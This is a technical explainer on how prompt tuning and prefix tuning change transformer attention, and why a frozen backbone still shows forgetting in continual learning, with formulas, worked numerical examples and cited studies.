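# Prompt tuning, prefix tuning and forgetting: why outputs can drift when the backbone is frozen

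## Forgetting, and what a frozen model leaves open to change

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning adapt a large neural network to a new task by training a small set of extra vectors (lists of numbers) that the network processes along with its ordinary input. The network's existing weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training, stay fixed. Researchers often use these methods for continual learning, in which a model must learn one task after another and still do the earlier ones. Accuracy on earlier tasks falls, often by several percentage points, even though the weights don't change.

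### Pre-trained transformers and attention

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training means running the network on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Pre-training is the first round of training, which uses a huge general collection of text or images and a lot of compute. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that starts from the pre-trained weights and uses examples of one particular task.

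Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Parameter-efficient methods, such as prompt tuning and prefix tuning, train a small set of added parameters and freeze the rest of the model, called the backbone. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (Coleman, Quarantiello et al., 2025) reports that these methods can match full fine-tuning while training far fewer parameters, but that they remain vulnerable to forgetting.

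Most of the backbones in this work are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or square patches of an image), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The step that matters most here is attention, by which each token gathers information from the others. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors: an attention query, an attention key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to pass on. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the formula is

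$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the attention queries, attention keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of an attention key.

For each token, the attention layer multiplies the token's query with every key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per key. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers.

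Because the weights must sum to one, any extra key takes weight from the others. If a fourth key with a score of 1 joins the three above, the first weight drops from 0.67 to 0.53. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning work by adding keys and values in this way.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its measurement

When a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, nothing penalises it for getting worse at A, so its weights drift away from values that suited A towards values that suit B. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues expected forgetting to be mild because they thought many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old task. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead showed drastic forgetting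 after even a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

Two numbers summarise how a method copes. Let $R_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $t$, out of $T$ tasks in all. Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters*, use the common definitions of final average accuracy, $A_T$, and forgetting, $F$:

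$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}\qquad\qquad F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{i,i}-R_{T,i}\right)$$

An invented run of three tasks shows the arithmetic, with accuracies in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 88 | |
| After training on task 3 | 78 | 83 | 85 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, 82. Accuracy on task 1 fell by 12 points after the model first learned it, and accuracy on task 2 fell by 5, so average forgetting is 8.5 points. Task 3 is left out because the model learned no task after it.

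Papers differ in both definitions, which matters when comparing their tables. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a task's final accuracy from the best accuracy it reached earlier in training. In the paper's example, a task scores 0.7 when first learned, rises to 0.8, then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. This measure gives 0.3, while subtracting the final accuracy from the accuracy when first learned gives 0.2. The measure based on the best accuracy is never smaller than the other, and it is still in use, for instance in *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025).

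The term "average accuracy" is even easier to misread. In *LibContinual*, a software library that re-implements 19 continual-learning methods, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it for the mean of the scores after each successive task, and use "last accuracy" for the final score. The invented run scores 90, 86 and 82 at its three stages, so its average accuracy in that sense is 86, four points above its last accuracy.

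Neither average accuracy nor forgetting is enough on its own. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model that gets 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that gets 100% and then 0%. The second model also has zero forgetting, because it never learned the second task. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure to learn new tasks intransigence, and measure it as the accuracy gap on a new task between the model and a reference model trained on all the data at once.

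### What the model knows at test time

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or hard depending on what the model receives along with a test example. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sets out the standard division of these settings. In task-incremental learning, the model receives each test example along with the identity of its task. If it learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, it is told that a picture comes from the first task and only has to choose between cat and dog. Forgetting can then be ruled out by keeping a separate network for each task and using the right one. A separate frozen prompt and final layer for each task would do the same with far less storage.

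In class-incremental learning, the model is not told which task an input belongs to, so it must choose among cat, dog, cow and horse, even though it never trained on cats and cows in the same round. Most research on prompts for images uses this setting, which is also the more realistic one. Chaudhry and colleagues note that if a task held a single class, naming the task would give away the answer.

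In class-incremental learning, the forgetting score $F$ partly reflects the growing number of classes. If 100 classes are split into ten equal tasks, the model chooses among 10 classes when it is first tested on task 1 but among 100 at the end. The final test is harder, so even a model that had forgotten nothing would usually show some drop in accuracy.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the circumstances change, as when a system learns to drive in sunshine and later in snow. The model receives no label for the circumstances at test time, but it can answer correctly without identifying them.

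The usual remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, also called replay, which mixes old examples, or generated imitations of them, into the training for each new task. Privacy rules or storage limits may prevent this. A rehearsal-free method keeps no examples from past tasks, but it may still keep summaries, such as the mean and variance of some internal quantity for each old class. Several of the stronger prompt methods keep such summaries.

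### The usual image test bed

Much of the evidence on prompts and forgetting comes from one setup. Its backbone is ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs. The model cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and adds an extra "class token" to them. The final vector for that token is the feature, a numerical summary of the picture. A last layer, the classifier, turns the feature into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

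Researchers then split the classes of a labelled image set into ten tasks. Bui and colleagues use CIFAR-100 (100 classes of everyday objects, ten per task), ImageNet-R (200 classes shown in many artistic styles, twenty per task) and CUB-200 (200 bird species, twenty per task). The two baselines are sequential training, which runs through the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting, and joint training, which uses all the data at once and serves as an upper bound. Bui and colleagues report that joint training reaches 91.38% on CIFAR-100, 82.06% on ImageNet-R and 88.00% on CUB-200.

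High scores on this test bed depend heavily on the backbone. When Li and colleagues allowed only a single pass through the CIFAR-100 data, three prompt methods on a pre-trained ViT finished between 76% and 82%, while methods that trained a network from scratch finished between 5% and 25%. The tasks are also tidier than real ones. In another experiment, Li and colleagues pooled five image sets and compared tasks that were each one whole set with tasks that were each a random mixture of classes from all five. The last accuracy of the three prompt methods was 16 to 21 points lower on the mixed tasks. One method based on LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights instead of a prompt, dropped even further, by 27 points, though another gained 4.

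### Losing earlier tasks and losing pre-trained abilities

The forgetting score covers only the tasks in the sequence, but adaptation can also damage abilities the model gained in pre-training. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, call the loss of earlier tasks "horizontal forgetting" and the loss of general pre-trained knowledge "vertical forgetting". For example, if a hospital tunes a language model on medical text and the model then reasons worse about other subjects, that is vertical forgetting.

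The best evidence on this comes from language models. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models of 1 to 7 billion weights generally lost knowledge over successive rounds of instruction tuning, and that the larger ones lost more. But in *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned seven models of up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and loss.

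They also found that ordinary knowledge tests miss much of the damage. An 80-billion-weight Qwen model tuned on legal data scored 0.4% higher than before on a standard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness. Tuning on examples of instructions and good answers lowered the abilities they measured by 12.66% on average, while training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered them by less than 3%. LoRA did not remove the problem. Larger LoRA corrections improved legal performance more but also did more harm to the other abilities.

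Freezing the backbone guarantees only that removing the trained prompt restores the original model exactly, including its pre-trained abilities. While the prompt is in place, those abilities can degrade, because the prompt changes what the layers compute for every input that receives it. For example, a prompt that helps a model sort contracts could make it worse at French, and neither $A_T$ nor $F$ would reflect the loss.

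### What can still change

For the tasks in the sequence, a compact formula shows where the openings are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, a survey, write the scores that a prompted model gives to an input $x$ as

$$W^{\top}\phi(x;P_x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the frozen backbone, $P_x$ is the prompt for input $x$, $\phi(x;P_x)$ is the resulting feature and $W$ contains the classifier weights. Once $\phi$ is fixed, an old image's scores can change only if the contents of its prompt change, it receives a different prompt, or $W$ changes.

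An image's feature changes when training changes the prompt. If all tasks share one prompt, each new task updates the vectors that the old tasks relied on. An old image then produces a different feature even though the backbone weights are the same, which is called representation drift. Bui and colleagues observe that when the backbone is frozen, the prompt is the only source of drift in attention. *GAP-Prompt* (2026) treats forgetting in shared prompts as inevitable and adds a training penalty to keep the features of the layers that use them close to their previous values.

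Prompt selection can go wrong even if every old prompt stays unchanged. Many methods keep a pool of prompts, each with a stored vector called a selection key. For each input, they compute a summary called the selection query and use the prompts whose selection keys best match it. These keys and queries are separate from the ones in attention. As training adjusts the selection keys or adds new prompts to the pool, an image from an earlier task may start to receive a prompt meant for a later one, which is called selection drift. This does not happen with a single shared prompt, because there is nothing to select.

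The classifier can misclassify an old image even when the image's feature has not changed. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", well above every other class. A later task adds the class "lynx", and the new classifier weights give the same picture 6.0 for "lynx". The model now answers "lynx", although the feature and the "cat" score are unchanged. Bui and colleagues note that class-incremental training biases a classifier towards the classes it learned most recently, and they retune the classifier after every task to correct this. Classifier drift affects both shared and task-specific prompts, because class-incremental learning chooses an answer by comparing the scores of all the classes.

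## How prompt tuning and prefix tuning change attention

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning both add trained vectors that the real tokens, those from the text or image, can attend to. The two methods differ in where these vectors enter the network and whether the network then processes them.

### Vectors added once, at the input

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, worked with T5, a language model from Google. T5 begins by looking up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token of the text. If a user writes instructions in front of the text, those words add more embeddings, but only ones the model already has in its vocabulary. Prompt tuning puts vectors of free numbers there instead. With $p$ prompt tokens and $n$ text tokens, the first layer receives

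$$[P;X]\in\mathbb{R}^{(p+n)\times d}$$

a table with one row per token and $d$ numbers in each row. From there on the model handles all $p+n$ rows in the same way. Training traces the error back through the frozen layers and adjusts only the numbers in $P$.

Lester and colleagues looked up which vocabulary embeddings lay nearest to each trained vector. Each vector's neighbours were close in meaning, such as "technology" and "technologies", but the prompt as a whole did not read as an instruction. Prompt length mattered less in bigger models. Most sizes of T5 needed more than one prompt token to do well and gained little beyond 20, while the largest, with 11 billion weights, did well with one.

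### Fresh vectors at every layer

Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, brought the idea to vision transformers in two versions. In the shallow version, the trained vectors join the class token and the image patches at the first layer and pass through the whole network with them. The deep version gives each layer its own trained vectors:

$$[x_i,\ \_\ ,E_i]=L_i([x_{i-1},P_{i-1},E_{i-1}])$$

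Here $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer, $x$ is the class token's vector, $E$ holds the patch vectors and $P_{i-1}$ holds the trained vectors for that layer. The blank on the left marks the outputs at the prompt positions, which the network discards and replaces with new trained vectors before the next layer.

Placing the prompt before or after the patches makes no difference, because the trained vectors are inserted after the model adds position information, and attention does not otherwise depend on order.

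### Keys and values added directly

Prefix tuning, which is slightly older than prompt tuning, trains a layer's keys and values directly instead of computing them from a prompt vector (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*). Li and Liang trained one key and one value per prompt token in every layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Continual-learning methods often do this in only some layers. These prompt tokens have no attention query, so they gather nothing from the text and produce no output. The sequence therefore keeps its length, whereas prompt tuning makes it longer (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*).

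Papers differ on where they insert the trained vectors. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) inserts them after the layer has applied its key and value matrices. *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) inserts them before, so the matrices multiply them like any other token. Both versions train the same number of parameters. If the frozen matrices are invertible, both can produce the same keys and values, though a training step of the same size changes those keys and values by different amounts.

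Li and Liang found that training the keys and values directly was unstable and slightly lowered final performance. Results depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. They therefore stored a shorter vector for each prompt token and trained a feedforward network that turned it into that token's keys and values for all layers. This is called reparameterisation. After training, they saved the network's output as the prefix and discarded the network.

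The extra network is large. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, so one prompt token needs 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Each stored vector in this experiment had 512 numbers, and a single layer that maps 512 numbers to 49,152 has about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the 250,000 numbers in the finished prefix.

It is less clear why this helps. Le and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from computing the key and the value from one vector. They prove, for a simplified model, that keys and values linked in this way can be estimated from fewer examples, and their experiments on images and text support this. Prompt tuning has the link built in, because a layer computes the key and the value from the same prompt vector. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024), prefix tuning with the extra network also beat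 direct training from every starting point in the comparison. But the version with the extra network trained far more parameters, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from the link and how much from the size.

### What one real token receives

Take one real token at some layer, with attention query $q$. The real tokens supply keys $k_1,\dots,k_N$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_N$, and the prompt tokens supply keys $k^P_1,\dots,k^P_L$ and values $v^P_1,\dots,v^P_L$. A single softmax covers them all, so the token's output is

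$$o=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}v_j+\sum_{m=1}^{L}e^{s^P_m}v^P_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j}+\sum_{m=1}^{L}e^{s^P_m}},\qquad s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\quad s^P_m=\frac{q\cdot k^P_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This formula holds for prompt tuning, deep prompts and prefix tuning; only the source of $k^P$ and $v^P$ differs. A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head works on its own slice of the vectors, and the formula applies within each head.

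He and colleagues rearrange it into a form that is easier to read:

$$o=(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,o_{\text{prompt}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_m e^{s^P_m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}+\sum_m e^{s^P_m}}$$

Here $o_{\text{real}}$ is the attention output the token would have received from the real tokens alone, $o_{\text{prompt}}$ is the softmax-weighted average of the prompt values alone, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt.

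Suppose again that three real tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. Without a prompt, the output is 14.2. If we add a prompt token with a score of 1 and a value of 50, it takes a share $\lambda$ of 0.20, and the output becomes 0.80 × 14.2 + 0.20 × 50, or about 21.3.

The share of attention that goes to the prompt depends on how many prompt tokens and input tokens there are. If all scores were equal, 25 prompt tokens would take 11% of the attention next to the 197 tokens of a standard image (196 patches and the class token), but only about 1% next to a text of 2,000 tokens. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak results of prefix tuning on recent language models to this trade-off, in which lengthening either the prefix or the input weakens the influence of the other. Its method moves the trained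 part out of the softmax and adds it to the attention output separately.

### Which prompts read the input

Most language models that generate text are causal, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Because the prompt comes first, its tokens never attend to the text that follows, so their keys and values in every layer are the same whatever that text is. Running the prompt through the model alone, saving those keys and values, and inserting them as a prefix would therefore give identical outputs. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that every soft prompt, their term for a prompt trained at the input, is also a prefix.

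A prompt cannot always do what a prefix of the same length can. A prefix can hold any numbers at the tenth layer, while a prompt can put there only what the nine frozen layers below can produce from it. Li and Liang tested the effect of this limit by training only the input vectors of GPT-2 on a task that turns tables into restaurant descriptions. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Ten trained input vectors scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9, so doubling their number did not improve the score. The gap may depend on the model, since Lester and colleagues found that on T5 with 11 billion weights, input vectors alone matched full fine-tuning on a set of eight language-understanding tasks.

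Image encoders and T5's encoder have no causal mask, so every token attends to every other. A prompt token added at the input therefore gathers information from the image in the first layer. By the second layer, its key and value depend on the image, so no fixed prefix can reproduce them. Lester and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model can adjust the task information to each example. It also makes drift harder to analyse, because a change to the prompt reaches the later layers mixed with the content of each image.

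Deep prompts don't carry information from the image into the next layer, because each layer discards the outputs at the prompt positions. The prompt keys and values that the real tokens attend to are therefore computed only from that layer's own trained vectors. For the real tokens, a deep prompt is a prefix whose keys and values come from the same vectors.

### Prompt tokens as experts

*Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* interprets the attention formula as a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, several sub-networks (the experts) each produce an output, and a gate sets how much each output counts. In ordinary attention, each real token $j$ acts as an expert. When the layer computes the output of token $i$, the output of expert $j$ and its score are

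$$f_j=x_jW_V,\qquad s_{i,j}=\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens' vectors and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the frozen weight matrices. Both expressions contain $x_j$, so both change from one image to the next. Prefix tuning adds one new expert for each prompt token $m$:

$$f_{N+m}=p^V_mW_V,\qquad s_{i,N+m}=\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}(p^K_m)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

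The new expert's output does not depend on $x$, so it is the same for every image, but its score depends on $x_i$. Each prompt token therefore adds a fixed value with a weight that depends on the input. For example, a prompt token trained on bird photographs might get a large weight from patches that show feathers and almost none from patches of sky.

In practice the weights may vary less than this suggests. When Petrov and colleagues trained prefixes for LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the attention given to each prompt position stayed nearly constant across texts, so the prefix pushed every token in roughly the same direction. They suspect a conflict between two roles of the same vector, which in their set-up produces both the key that attracts attention and the value that sets the direction. Using separate key and value vectors would remove that conflict, but also the link between key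 and value that Le and colleagues found useful.

The paper on mixtures of experts describes another possible problem with prompt-token scores. Because the scores are linear in $x_i$, the error in estimating the prompt may shrink only as fast as a power of $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. At that rate, even ten times as much data would help little. The proposed fix adds a non-linear function of the score to the score itself.

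This reading is useful for continual learning because it separates values from weights. If a prompt is frozen after its task, its values stay constant, and the weights an old image gives them at that layer depend only on the image's own vectors there. A later update to a shared prompt can change the values, the weights or both, so the conditions for leaving old outputs unchanged have two parts.

### Adapters and LoRA

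Adapters and LoRA also freeze the backbone, but they change a token's vector by calculation instead of adding tokens to attend to. An adapter is a small network inserted into a layer. He and colleagues write it as

$$h\leftarrow h+f(hW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

where $h$ is a token's vector at that point. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks it from $d$ numbers to $r$, the function $f$ usually sets negative numbers to zero, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers.

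LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, so $W$ becomes $W+W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$. For an input vector $x$, the result $h=xW$ changes to

$$h\leftarrow h+s\cdot xW_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor fixed before training. In the version that He and colleagues describe, LoRA corrects the matrices that produce attention queries and values.

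Prefix tuning fits the same pattern. If $K^P$ and $V^P$ hold the prompt's keys and values as rows, and the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ is left out for brevity, then

$$h\leftarrow(1-\lambda)h+\lambda\,\text{softmax}(xW_Q{K^P}^{\top})V^P$$

The prompt keys take the place of $W_{\text{down}}$ and the prompt values take the place of $W_{\text{up}}$. The number of prompt tokens limits the change in the same way as $r$, because the added part is always a mixture of the same few vectors. The softmax weights are also positive and sum to one, so the added part can only be a weighted average of the prompt values, scaled by $\lambda$.

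| Method | Is the original vector scaled down? | Can it change which real tokens get more attention than others, within the layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning or deep prompt | Yes, by $1-\lambda$ | No |
| Adapter after attention | No | No |
| LoRA on queries and values | No | Yes, through the queries |

LoRA also has the practical advantage that its correction can be merged into the weights, so the adapted model does no extra computation at test time (*A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, 2023). Prompt tokens always add entries to the attention sums, although Li and Liang found the effect on speed negligible because GPUs process the entries in parallel.

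### Counting the parameters

A typical prefix for an image model might use 25 key-value pairs in each of 6 layers, with 768 numbers in each vector. Each pair has two vectors, so the prefix contains

$$25\times2\times768\times6=230{,}400$$

numbers. A classifier for 200 classes needs a weight for each of the 768 numbers in the feature and a constant for each class, which makes 768 × 200 + 200 = 153,800 more. The classifier is thus two-thirds the size of the prefix, and in class-incremental learning it grows with every new class.

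The table compares these figures with those for other set-ups. The adapter and LoRA rows are worked examples for ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and they omit constant terms.

| What is trained | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning on the largest T5, 5 prompt tokens | 5 × 4,096 | 20,480 |
| Prompt at the input of ViT-B/16, 50 prompt tokens | 50 × 768 | 38,400 |
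| Deep prompt, 50 prompt tokens per layer | 50 × 768 × 12 | 460,800 |
| Prefix, 25 pairs in 6 layers | 25 × 2 × 768 × 6 | 230,400 |
| One adapter per layer, $r=8$ | 2 × 768 × 8 × 12 | 147,456 |
| LoRA on queries and values, $r=8$ | 2 × 2 × 768 × 8 × 12 | 294,912 |
| Classifier for 200 classes | 768 × 200 + 200 | 153,800 |
| Full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 | all weights | about 86 million |

The prefix is about 0.27% of the backbone's size. Separate prefixes for ten tasks would total 2.3 million parameters, still under 3%. Storage rarely limits these methods, and a difference in parameter count does not by itself explain a difference in accuracy.

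### What a prompt cannot express

Within one layer, a prompt cannot change the ratios between the attention weights of the real tokens. In the worked example, the prompt token cut the first two weights from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.53 and 0.20, and the first remained about 2.7 times the second. Petrov and colleagues prove this in general. The prompt adds a term to the denominator that all real tokens share, which scales their weights down by the same factor. Full fine-tuning can reorder the weights because it can change the attention queries and keys.

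They showed the consequence on a small transformer pre-trained to sort numbers in ascending order, which attended first to the smallest numbers. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order by moving its attention to the largest numbers. Prefix tuning failed to teach this, and the model kept attending to the zeros. They concluded that prompts can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

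That conclusion is too strong for deep networks. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs are fixed, but a prompt in the first layer changes the vectors that reach the second layer, and therefore the second layer's attention queries and keys. Wang and colleagues measured attention in modern language models and found that prefixes changed the patterns considerably, with longer prefixes changing them more. The models still performed poorly with prefix tuning, so Wang and colleagues doubt that fixed attention patterns cause the poor performance.

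*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a single-layer transformer, under mild assumptions about its weights, there are two examples that no prompt of any length can fit. Both examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. The shared token produces the same attention query, so the prompt pushes its output in the same direction in both cases, and the examples are chosen so that no single direction suits both targets. In a test with 10-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while a LoRA correction with $r=2$ reduced it almost to zero.

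They also proved that, for some sets of $n$ examples, a one-layer transformer needs at least $n$ prompt tokens, or $n\times d$ parameters. LoRA can fit $n$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $n\times d$. The two quantities grow at the same rate, so the theorem does not prove that LoRA is more efficient, though it may be.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of result to transformers of any depth and with any weights. The number of input-output pairs that a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length, up to a ceiling set by the model's weights and the maximum size of its token vectors. This is because attention takes averages, and adding one more token to a very long prompt hardly changes the average. Every transformer has such a ceiling, but the prompts people train, which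 have 5 to 100 tokens, may be far too short to reach it.

Some theorems that seem to contradict this apply to transformers whose weights are designed to look up answers stored in the prompt, and pre-trained models are not built that way. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function from a broad class when given a suitable prompt. Petrov and colleagues proved that, in a specially built transformer, a single trained vector can encode any table that maps each possible input token to an output token. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one such construction would need a prompt with more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to store two pairs of short sequences.

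Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, examine how the limits of prompt tuning depend on what a model learned in pre-training. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new random bias for every sequence, so that the networks learned to estimate the bias from earlier flips. Then they adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained prompt vectors gave the best possible predictions and did better than any real sequence of six flips.

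The same method failed when half the sequences came from a coin with a 20% bias and half from one with an 80% bias. An ideal predictor should consider both coins and settle on one after a few flips. A prompt works like evidence about the coin, so it pushes the network towards a single estimate instead of leaving two open. Tuning the weights could solve the problem. A shared prompt in continual learning also has to serve several tasks, but the comparison is loose, because an image usually gives many more clues about what it shows than six flips give about a coin.

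### Removing the prompt

If the prompt tokens are deleted, the sums over them in the attention formula vanish and $\lambda$ becomes zero. The first layer then has the same input and output as before tuning, and so does every later layer, so the original features are restored exactly. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* (2024) describes visual prompts as preserving the model's original behaviour, which is true only in the sense that removing them restores it.

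Setting the trained numbers to zero does not switch off a prompt or prefix. A key of zeros has a score of 0, and $e^0$ is 1, so it still takes attention from the real tokens. In the worked example, a prompt token with a zero key and a zero value would take 8% of the attention and lower the output from 14.2 to 13.1. In contrast, setting $W_{\text{up}}$ to zero switches off adapters and LoRA completely. Removing them also restores the original model, as removing a prompt or prefix does, unless someone has merged the LoRA correction into the weights.

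Reinserting a saved prompt also restores the features exactly, so putting the prompt from task 3 back in after task 10 gives every image the same feature it had after task 3. Jia and colleagues rely on this to serve many tasks from one copy of the backbone, storing only a prompt and a classifier for each task.

The unprompted model also provides a fixed reference for methods that must infer which task an image belongs to. HiDe-Prompt, a continual-learning method that keeps a separate prompt for each task, first runs the image through the backbone without a prompt and uses the resulting feature to decide which prompt to insert. That feature doesn't change as tasks are added. However, the small output layer that selects the prompt from this feature is trained and must be updated as new tasks arrive.

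## When a prompt update leaves earlier outputs unchanged

When training on a new task updates a shared prompt, the effect on old images depends on how the update aligns with their attention queries. A large update can leave what the model computes for those images unchanged, and a much smaller one can seriously degrade it.

Suppose a single attention head has one real token and one prompt token, and a query from an old image gives both a score of 0. Each token then gets half of the attention. The real token's value is 1 and the prompt token's value is 2, so the output is 1.5. The table shows the output after a later task changes the prompt's key, its value, or both.

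| What training changed | Prompt score | Prompt value | Attention to the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| The key | ln 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| The value | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | ln 3 | 5/3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A score of ln 3, about 1.10, gives the prompt token three times the weight of the real token, because $e^{\ln 3}=3$. In the last row the two changes happen to cancel.

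The formula $o=(1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,o_{\text{prompt}}$ splits the drift into parts. Let a prime mark the quantities after the update. The update does not touch the real tokens, so $o_{\text{real}}$ stays the same, and subtracting the old output from the new one gives

$$o'-o=\lambda\,(o'_{\text{prompt}}-o_{\text{prompt}})+(\lambda'-\lambda)(o'_{\text{prompt}}-o_{\text{real}})$$

The left-hand term is the change in the prompt's contribution, multiplied by its old share of attention. The right-hand term is the change in that share, multiplied by the difference between the prompt's contribution and the image's. When only the key changes, the drift is 0.25 × (2 − 1) = 0.25. When only the value changes, it is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1.

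### The condition for an ordinary layer

A linear layer multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes the matrix to $W+\Delta W$, the output becomes $xW+x\Delta W$, so it stays the same exactly when $x\Delta W=0$. If several old inputs are stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the condition becomes $X\Delta W=0$. Every column of $\Delta W$ must then lie in the null space of $X$, the set of vectors that $X$ maps to zero. For example, if the old inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), training can change the third row of $W$ freely but must leave the first two rows fixed.

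Attention has no such simple rule, because the change to the prompt passes through a softmax. In a deep prompt, the same vector also produces both the key and the value, so the output contains a product of two quantities that both depend on the update. In *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) handle this by keeping two intermediate results fixed for old tokens: their attention scores for the prompt and the weighted sum of prompt values they receive. Each requirement is linear in the update when everything else is held fixed.

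### Deriving the two conditions

Lu and colleagues analyse deep prompts in a vision transformer. At one layer, let $X$ hold the vectors of an old image's $N$ real tokens and $P$ the layer's $L$ trained prompt vectors, one per row. Before attention, the layer standardises every token's vector, a step called LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(z)=\frac{z-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\odot\alpha+\beta$$

Here $\mu_z$ and $\sigma_z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are frozen vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The layer then computes the queries of the real tokens, $Q=\text{LN}(X)W_Q+b_Q$, and the prompt's keys and values:

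$$K_P=\text{LN}(P)W_K+b_K,\qquad V_P=\text{LN}(P)W_V+b_V$$

The vectors $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $b_V$ are frozen constants. With $K_X$ and $V_X$ for the keys and values of the real tokens, the attention formula in matrix form is

$$O=S_XV_X+S_PV_P,\qquad [S_X\ \ S_P]=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K_X^{\top}\ \ K_P^{\top}]}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $S_X$ holds the attention weights on the real tokens and $S_P$ those on the prompt tokens. The matrices $Q$, $K_X$ and $V_X$ depend only on the old image and the frozen weights. An update to the prompt can therefore reach the output only through $K_P$ and $V_P$.

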